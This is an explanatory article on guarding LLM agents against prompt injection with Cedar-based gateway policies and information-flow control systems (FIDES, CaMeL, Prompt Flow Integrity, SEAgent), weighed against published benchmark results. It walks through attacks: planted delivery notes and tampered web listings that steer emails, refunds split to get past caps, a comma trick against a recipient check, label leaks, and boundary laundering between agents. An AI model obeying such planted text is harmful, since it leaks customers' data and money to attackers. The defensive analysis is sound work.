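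None of this confirms that the policy matches what the author meant, and AWS leaves a person to judge that. Its advice on wording the rules also helps people who write them by hand. "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by each customer or three to each account, and "after a transfer" could include one that failed. AWS also warns authors to state exactly where a limit begins, since "more than three" and "at least three" differ by one action. Its refund example for John shows how easy this is to get wrong.

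Some requirements can't become policies. AWS's example is an instruction to act in the customer's best financial interest, which sets no condition on any particular call. A ban on wire transfers at weekends is precise enough, but Dogwood can't identify the day of the week.

The people who know the rules often don't write the agent's code. Keeping the policy outside that code lets a security or compliance team change a refund limit without asking a programmer to edit every tool. But the team has to update the policy if a developer renames `amount` or adds a second refund tool with its own currency field. Default denial helps with new tools by blocking them until someone permits them.

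### Many small refunds

A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total refunded. If the maximum is 500 dollars per refund, an agent can still make 100 refunds of 450 dollars, for a total of 45,000 dollars. A temporal policy can add up the amounts within a session and refuse a call that would take the total too high. In an example from AWS, the policy blocks any transfer that would bring the total within five minutes to 3,000 dollars or more, so the agent can make two transfers of 1,000 dollars but not a third.

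A small error in such a rule can make it useless. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a 5,000-dollar cap and an agent that sends three transfers of 2,000 dollars at the same moment. If the rule adds up responses instead of requests, it can let all three through, because a response exists only once a transfer has finished.

| Transfer | Total if the rule adds requests | Decision | Total if it adds responses | Decision |
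|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2,000 | allow | $0 | allow |
| Second | $4,000 | allow | $0 | allow |
| Third | $6,000 | deny | $0 | allow |

Counting requests may have its own drawback. Amazon's authoring guide says refused attempts count toward a limit, but its reference documentation says the engine records a request event for each authorized request. If refused attempts count, a planted note could make the agent request one enormous refund, which would be refused but still use up the allowance for legitimate ones. A developer should test whether refused attempts count before relying on a cap.

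The more serious weakness is that the history covers only one session, and the application supplies the session's ID. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a caller can get a new count by starting a new session. The shop's server should therefore create the ID itself, but a customer could still open ten chats and collect up to the limit in each. Amazon says the policy engine can't enforce a cap across a customer's sessions, however the policy is written. It has separately added rate limiting at the gateway, which restricts how fast calls arrive rather than how much money they move.

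To enforce a firm limit, the shop should keep each customer's running total in its own database. The refund function, or an interceptor, can check the total and reserve the amount in one step, so that two simultaneous refunds can't both use the last 100 dollars.

The rule that requires an earlier lookup is just as strict in a new session. The history starts empty, so the engine refuses every refund until the agent has looked up the order again.

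Temporal policies also require the engine to keep a record of past calls, and checking that record takes longer as it grows. Cedar's formal analysis doesn't work on temporal conditions, so a team that adds them can no longer use it to look for conflicts across the whole set of rules. This is one reason to use ordinary Cedar rules wherever they are enough.

### Free text and calls that avoid the gateway

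A policy can easily compare an amount with a limit, but the body of an email is harder to check, because no simple condition separates an ordinary apology from one that includes somebody's home address. Even short text values can be hard to check. Cedar has no regular expressions, the usual tool for describing a text format exactly, and AWS's *Limitations* says that Cedar's pattern matching offers only a wildcard that stands for any characters. A shop could require every recipient to end in its own email domain. But if the email tool accepts several addresses separated by commas, an attacker could pass this check by putting his own address first and a shop address last. The tool should therefore accept only one recipient at a time.

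For longer text, a policy can use a Bedrock guardrail. One of AWS's examples rejects a customer's dispute if the description seems to contain a US Social Security number. The guardrail gives a confidence score, and the policy denies the call if the score is 0.2 or higher. The comparison with 0.2 is deterministic, but the score is an estimate that can be wrong. The policy can only allow or deny a call, so it can't remove the number and let the rest of the dispute through.

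AWS says that policy enforcement covers tool traffic routed through the gateway, so calls that take another path aren't checked. If a developer writes a refund tool as a function inside the agent's code, for example, its calls go straight to the payment provider. The action groups in Bedrock Agents Classic also call their Lambda functions directly. A shop that moves `refundOrder` behind a gateway therefore has to close the old path. It should let only the gateway run the function and keep the payment key where the agent's code can't read it.

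Temporal policies also don't control requests between a gateway and an agent in a different AWS account or Region. If a request passes through software outside AgentCore, that software has to forward an identity token, or Amazon's engine can't connect the calls to one session.

AWS prefers the gateway to checks inside each tool because companies struggle to audit rules scattered across their code, which is a fair argument for a large company. But a check inside the refund function works whichever path a call takes, and it can read the order record. The shop has good reason to use both, with the gateway enforcing general limits and the function checking the individual order.

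### The same value from two sources

A rule that compares an argument with an earlier result can still pass an attacker's value. Suppose the shop's staff use an agent that looks up suppliers on the web and emails them purchase orders. The policy permits emails only to addresses that the lookup tool returned in the same session. This blocks emails to addresses the model invented. But if an attacker has put his own address in a supplier's public listing, the lookup returns that address and the policy permits the email.

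The policy engine can't distinguish the attacker's address from a genuine one. Both are strings returned by an approved tool, and the history doesn't record who wrote the page that the tool read.

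## Can the system track where an argument came from?

Suppose the shop's agent still has `sendEmail`, and `getOrder` still returns the whole record with the delivery note. C-309 asks the agent to send the details of order 1182 to m.reed@example.com, her accountant. The agent looks up the order and makes this call:

| Argument | Value |
|---|---|
| `to` | m.reed@example.com |
| `body` | the details of order 1182, including her home address |

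Now suppose that Reed is a stranger who wrote the delivery note, and that C-309 only asked when her kettle would arrive. The note gets the agent to make exactly the same call. A rule that checks only the values has to treat the two emails alike. To send the email she asked for and block the planted one, the software must track where the address came from.

Since the event that reaches the Lambda function doesn't include provenance, the tracking has to happen earlier, in the runtime.

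### How labels work

Information-flow control is a technique from the 1970s for tracking data through a program. The software labels each piece of data, derives a label for anything made from it, and checks the labels before a sensitive operation. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to agents in a Microsoft research system called FIDES.

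FIDES uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have written it. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result.

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
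|---|---|---|
| C-309's message | trusted | C-309, the shop |
| Delivery note | untrusted | C-309, the shop, the driver |
| Text made from both | untrusted | C-309, the shop |

In symbols, if z is made from x and y, its label is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ⊔, called the join, gives the least restrictive label that covers both.

The runtime checks the labels when the model calls a tool. Each argument aᵢ has a label ℓᵢ, and the decision to call the tool has its own label, ℓ. The policy sets a limit π for the decision and a limit πᵢ for each argument. The call may run if

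ℓ ⊑ π, and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument,

where ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than". For `sendEmail`, the shop could require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient, but accept any body, since people often forward text that somebody else wrote.

Labeling what the model writes is difficult because any part of the prompt may have influenced any part of the output. The cautious choice is to give the output the join of all the labels in the prompt. After `getOrder` returns the note, the prompt contains untrusted text, so when the model copies the address that C-309 typed, the copy is labeled untrusted. The check then blocks both the planted email and the one she asked for.

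FIDES gets around this by hiding untrusted data from the model:

1. C-309 asks for the email. Her message is trusted, so everything in the prompt is trusted.
2. The model calls `getOrder`. The runtime stores the record in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, `#order_1`.
3. The model calls `sendEmail` with Reed's address and `#order_1` as the body. It has read nothing untrusted, so the decision and the address are both trusted.
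4. The runtime checks the labels, puts the record in place of the variable's name, and sends the email.

When C-309 only asks about her delivery, the planted note stays inside the variable, where it can't cause the model to send anything. FIDES lets the model open a variable if it needs the contents, but from then on the model's calls are untrusted and the check blocks `sendEmail`. If the shop labels each field of the record separately, the model can still see the price and the delivery date.

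A strict rule about who may read data would stop even the email that C-309 wanted, because Reed isn't on the list of people who may read her order. Costa and colleagues therefore describe a policy that lets data go to a new reader if the decision to send it was trusted, on the assumption that the user meant to share it.

### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which a group led by Debenedetti published in 2025, separates the planning from the reading more strictly. One model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A separate quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts information from it. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, passes values between the tools and the quarantined model. For C-309's request, the program might be:

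```python
order = get_order("1182")
summary = quarantined_llm("Summarize this order for an accountant.", order)
send_email(to="m.reed@example.com", body=summary)
```

The planning model writes all three lines before the agent looks up the order. The note may cause the quarantined model to write a false summary, but it can't add another `send_email` to the program.

This protects the choice of tools, but not every argument. Suppose C-309 says that her accountant's address is in the order record. The program then has to get the address from text that a stranger could also have written:

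```python
address = quarantined_llm("Find the accountant's email address.", order)
send_email(to=address, body=order)
```

Although the plan is exactly what she asked for, text in the note can still determine the recipient. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said her ID was in a recent message. Text in the message led the quarantined model to return the attacker's ID, and the agent gave the attacker access.

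CaMeL's labels are meant for this case. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. A policy could refuse to open the door for an ID that came from a guest's message, but Ji and colleagues describe no such policy in their test. Such a policy would also have stopped the owner from letting in his daughter this way.

#### What the policies cost

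Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, three times each, with its policies on and off. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, so they had an interest in the result. Some CaMeL runs didn't finish, and the attack counts below exclude them.

| System and model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
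| CaMeL, policies off, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies off, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

The policies stopped the few attacks that still worked, but CaMeL then completed little more than half as many tasks. The completion rates are imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks, and the 95% interval for CaMeL with policies on runs from about 11% to 64%. Garby and colleagues cite another group's similar result, in which CaMeL completed 7 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with policies on.

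The low attack rate without policies is weaker evidence about labels than it may seem, because writing the plan first was enough to stop almost all the attacks in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack. In those 97, the attacker needed a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the program already contained the necessary calls and the attacker only had to influence their arguments, as in the refund of order 2290.

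Planning in advance failed in two runs where the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. The program technically came from the user's request, but it would do whatever the file said. With the policies off, nothing stopped an attacker's instructions from running.

Randori keeps more of its usefulness because the planning model can endorse data, or mark it as trusted, before it sees any outside text. In both successful attacks on Randori, the agent's task was to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Without endorsement, the check blocked this attack, but the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 26 of 48 instead of 31.

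#### Leaks in the tracking

An interpreter can also lose track of a label. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss information that a program reveals by skipping a line. The following program is a version of an old textbook example. Suppose `balance` is secret:

```python
large = True
small = True
if balance > 10000:
    small = False
if small:
    large = False
if large:
    send_email(to="outsider@example.com", body="Hello")
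```

If the balance is 20,000, the program sets `small` to false and the interpreter labels that value secret. The program skips `large = False`, so the interpreter never updates the label on `large`. The last condition therefore looks public, and the program sends the email. If the balance is 5,000, the program sets `large` to false and sends nothing. The outsider can therefore tell whether the balance is above 10,000 from whether he gets an email.

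When a program fails, CaMeL also reruns it from a loop that the interpreter doesn't track. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

An attacker would still have to get the planning model to write a suitable program, which is hard if the model reads only trusted text. But these faults are a reason to doubt any tracking system that nobody has formally checked. Garby and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to check that their own interpreter carries labels correctly through every program, including code that a model writes while the agent runs. The proof doesn't show that a developer gave a tool's results the right label.

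#### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that running CaMeL inside each agent doesn't protect a team of agents, such as a supervisor and its collaborators. (Co-author Ilia Shumailov also worked on CaMeL.) The researchers asked a team of three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database.

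1. The database agent returned the records. Its planning model never saw them.
2. The supervisor had the records summarized. Its planning model didn't see them either.
3. The supervisor put the summary into a message asking the notification agent to send it.
4. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

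The supervisor's interpreter had labelled the summary as untrusted, but the label disappeared when the text became another agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction part and a data part. The interpreter rejects any instruction part that depends on a tool's output, and the labels stay attached to the data.

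The researchers tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in larger tests.

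On 112 tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, these drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The separation may therefore lower completion rates less as models improve. But the researchers ran all of these tests without policies on argument values, which halved CaMeL's usefulness in the banking tests.

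### Prompt Flow Integrity asks about unsafe data

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, split the agent in two by privilege. A trusted agent has the user's full permissions and sees only trusted data. An untrusted agent reads everything else, and its credentials give it access only to harmless tools and public files. When a tool returns untrusted text, the trusted agent receives an ID such as `#DATA0` instead. It can pass the ID to a tool, or ask the untrusted agent a question about the text and receive the answer as another ID.

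Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from data injection, in which the attacker's text contains false information but no instructions. The agent uses the information because the user's task calls for it. If C-309 asks the agent to find her accountant's address on the web, an attacker only has to publish a page with the wrong address.

Replacing text with IDs prevents prompt injection. To catch data injections, the runtime tracks where each ID goes. The user gets an alert with the text, its source and the proposed use if the trusted agent puts an ID into a call that the untrusted agent isn't allowed to make, such as `sendEmail`, or if untrusted text is about to appear in the agent's final answer. The user must also approve before the trusted agent follows instructions in an outside document, for example to install a program.

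The researchers tested the system on AgentDojo and on operating-system tasks from AgentBench, after adding data injections to both.

| | AgentDojo | AgentBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent: tasks completed, ignoring attacks | 81% | 89% |
| Ordinary agent: tasks completed with no successful attack | 12% | 0% |
| Prompt Flow Integrity: tasks completed with no successful attack | 62% | 68% |
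| Prompt Flow Integrity: alerts per task | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Alerts per task if the agent asked before every call | 4.11 | 1.84 |
| Extra time | 63% | 215% |
| Extra tokens | 91% | 254% |

No attack succeeded against Prompt Flow Integrity with any of the four models tested, but the researchers counted an attack as stopped whenever the user got an alert. A user who clicked "approve" would have let the attack through. The result therefore shows that the system alerted users at the right moments, but not how often they would have responded correctly.

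Kim and colleagues also report no false alarms, because they define a false alarm as an alert about trusted data or a harmless tool. By that definition, asking C-309 to approve a genuine news summary from the web is a correct alert, though she would probably see it as an interruption. She can reduce the alerts by permanently trusting a source, but if she trusted the shop's order records, a later delivery note would enter the trusted agent's prompt without being hidden.

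Most of the lost tasks failed because the models handled the IDs badly. The researchers examined 108 cases in which the ordinary agent completed a task and Prompt Flow Integrity didn't. Invalid use of an ID accounted for 55% of these failures, and badly formed questions to the untrusted agent for another 21%. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so newer ones might lose fewer tasks. Newer models would still trigger the alerts, because those depend on where the data goes.

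### SEAgent checks the path between tools and agents

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues published SEAgent, a framework for mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program regardless of what its own code permits. They define privilege escalation broadly, as any action beyond the minimum the user's request needs. It can start from a malicious user, a tool's result, a poisoned document database, a message from another agent, or an untrustworthy agent that someone has installed.

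SEAgent labels tools, agents and databases rather than individual values, and keeps a graph of which of them has passed information to which. A tool's labels describe what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are private or could contain a stranger's text. One of the published rules blocks a call if the path to it begins at an outside source whose results nobody has filtered, the tool being called writes or executes something, and the operation is at least moderately sensitive. If the shop labelled `getOrder` as an unfiltered outside source and `sendEmail` as a highly sensitive tool that writes, the rule would block both of the emails to Reed, because both follow the same path from `getOrder` to the agent to `sendEmail`. The graph doesn't record that C-309 typed the address in one case and that it came from the note in the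 other. A rule can also test an argument's value, but that wouldn't distinguish the two emails, because the address is the same in both.

The graph is more useful when several agents work together. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a user installs a web search agent from an unverified source. Whenever the user searches for something, the agent also asks the household's smart lock agent to open the front door. This is a confused deputy attack on the lock agent, because the search agent has no access to the lock itself. SEAgent detects the path from the unverified agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool and blocks the call. The researchers demonstrated this in a case study because they found no large benchmark for such attacks.

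On AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes attacks through tool results, the attack success rate fell from 39.14% for an unprotected agent to 0%. It was also 0% on InjecAgent, another test of planted instructions, including a version with poisoned documents.

Utility and cost come from different tests.

| Test | What it measured | Unprotected | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, one tool | correct calls | 70.3% | 74.7% |
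| API-Bank, two tools | correct calls | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| API-Bank, three or more tools | correct calls | 63.4% | 67.9% |
| AWS travel scenario | goals achieved | 72.0% | 74.2% |
| AWS travel scenario | tokens used | 4,711 | 3,181 |
| AWS mortgage scenario | goals achieved | 52.5% | 63.1% |
| AWS mortgage scenario | tokens used | 5,199 | 3,172 |

In the AWS scenarios, the researchers didn't label the tools or enforce the policies, so those figures reflect SEAgent's way of managing memory and can't show how its rules affect performance. They also report no task completion rate for AgentDojo, where the attack rate was zero. A rule that forbids sensitive actions after the agent has read outside text will stop many attacks there, but it could also stop many of the users' own tasks. CaMeL's results on the same benchmark suggest this is a serious possibility.

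SEAgent wrongly blocked only two API-Bank tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid this. But anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, so the change would also let an attacker's text through.

SEAgent also has to carry its records from one user message to the next. It clears both the graph and the conversation after each round. When the user writes again, a model picks the relevant earlier entries, and the software restores their links to the tools that produced them. Keeping the whole graph would make every later action suspicious because of an old web search, while an instruction from that search could take effect later with no record of its source if SEAgent cleared only the graph.

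### Tasks that depend on a stranger's text

Hiding untrusted text works as long as the agent can plan without reading it. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by hand and found that the right next step depended on a tool's result in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. Alice's emailed to-do list, which caused trouble for Progent, is also a task where the next step depends on a tool's result.

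As a compromise, FIDES lets the agent ask a quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no can't contain a planted instruction, so the policy may let the planning model see it. But an attacker can still choose the answer. If the question is whether a customer's photograph shows a broken kettle, the attacker can gain 45 dollars by causing a false "yes".

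The other option is to let the planning model read the text and accept that its later calls are untrusted. How much this costs is clearest for an agent that never hides anything. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, turning on the policies had these effects when nobody was attacking:

| Simulated workplace | Ordinary agent, policies off | Ordinary agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
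| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In banking and Slack, nearly everything the ordinary agent did after its first lookup counted as untrusted. FIDES recovered part of the loss by keeping text in variables. It did worse in travel, where the policies permitted most of the tools anyway and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

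More precise tracking might avoid some of these losses. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced a call's sensitive arguments, and NeuroTaint, which follows labels through a system's models as well as its ordinary code. For C-309's email, such software would need to establish that the model took Reed's address from her message, even though the note was also in the prompt. This would be an estimate of the model's behaviour, and a wrong estimate could let the planted email through.

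### How often should the user decide?

When a check refuses a call, the agent can ask the user to approve it instead of giving up. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should count these requests, because many ordinary agents already ask before every consequential action. They found that even basic information-flow control cut the number of approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the tasks completed.

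Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES. It gives the planning model the labels on its data and a description of which calls the policy will refuse, so the model can plan accordingly. It also lets the user endorse a document instead of approving each call. If an email contains ten things to do, she can approve the email once, where FIDES would need ten approvals. Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without the user's help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals. On WASP, a benchmark whose tasks never depend on untrusted text, it needed no approvals.

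The researchers assumed that the user approves every legitimate request and counted approvals only in runs without attacks, so the measurements don't show whether she would notice a bad request. Endorsement also makes mistakes more serious, since carelessly endorsing one forged email lets the agent carry out all ten of the attacker's instructions.

### What the guarantees assume

The claims that these systems make are narrower than "no prompt injection", and each depends on conditions that the system can't check for itself.

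| System | What it prevents | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Untrusted data deciding a protected call, or private data going directly to someone who may not read it | The user, the tool descriptions and the tools' code are trustworthy, and the labels and policies are right |
| CaMeL | A stranger's text adding a call to the plan | The user's request is trustworthy, and no other agent treats the output as instructions. Protecting the arguments also requires a suitable policy |
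| Prompt Flow Integrity | Untrusted data reaching a privileged tool without an alert | The tools work correctly, the labels are right, and the user refuses bad requests |
| SEAgent | Calls on a forbidden path | The tools come from a trusted source, the labels are right, and a rule covers the path, since SEAgent allows anything that matches no rule |

FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another. It doesn't prevent an observer from inferring information from the agent's choice of tools or the order of its calls. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee, but it would forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

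Correct labels are hard to assign. In the FIDES tests, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This works for testing enforcement, but a developer doesn't have a list of future attacks. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a payment suspicious by its amount and changed the password. The test treated the amount as trusted, although anyone who can send the user money can choose it.

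The supplier's address from the web directory has the same problem. If the shop labels the directory untrusted, its purchasing agent can't use any address from it without approval. If the shop labels it trusted, an attacker who changes one listing can get a false address treated as trusted. The label records only where the address came from, so someone still has to check that it is the supplier's, perhaps by calling a number from an old invoice.

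A label also doesn't show that the user is entitled to what she asks for. FIDES, CaMeL and Prompt Flow Integrity all treat the user's message as trusted, so if a customer types her neighbour's order number, the number passes the integrity check. The function still has to look up who owns the order.
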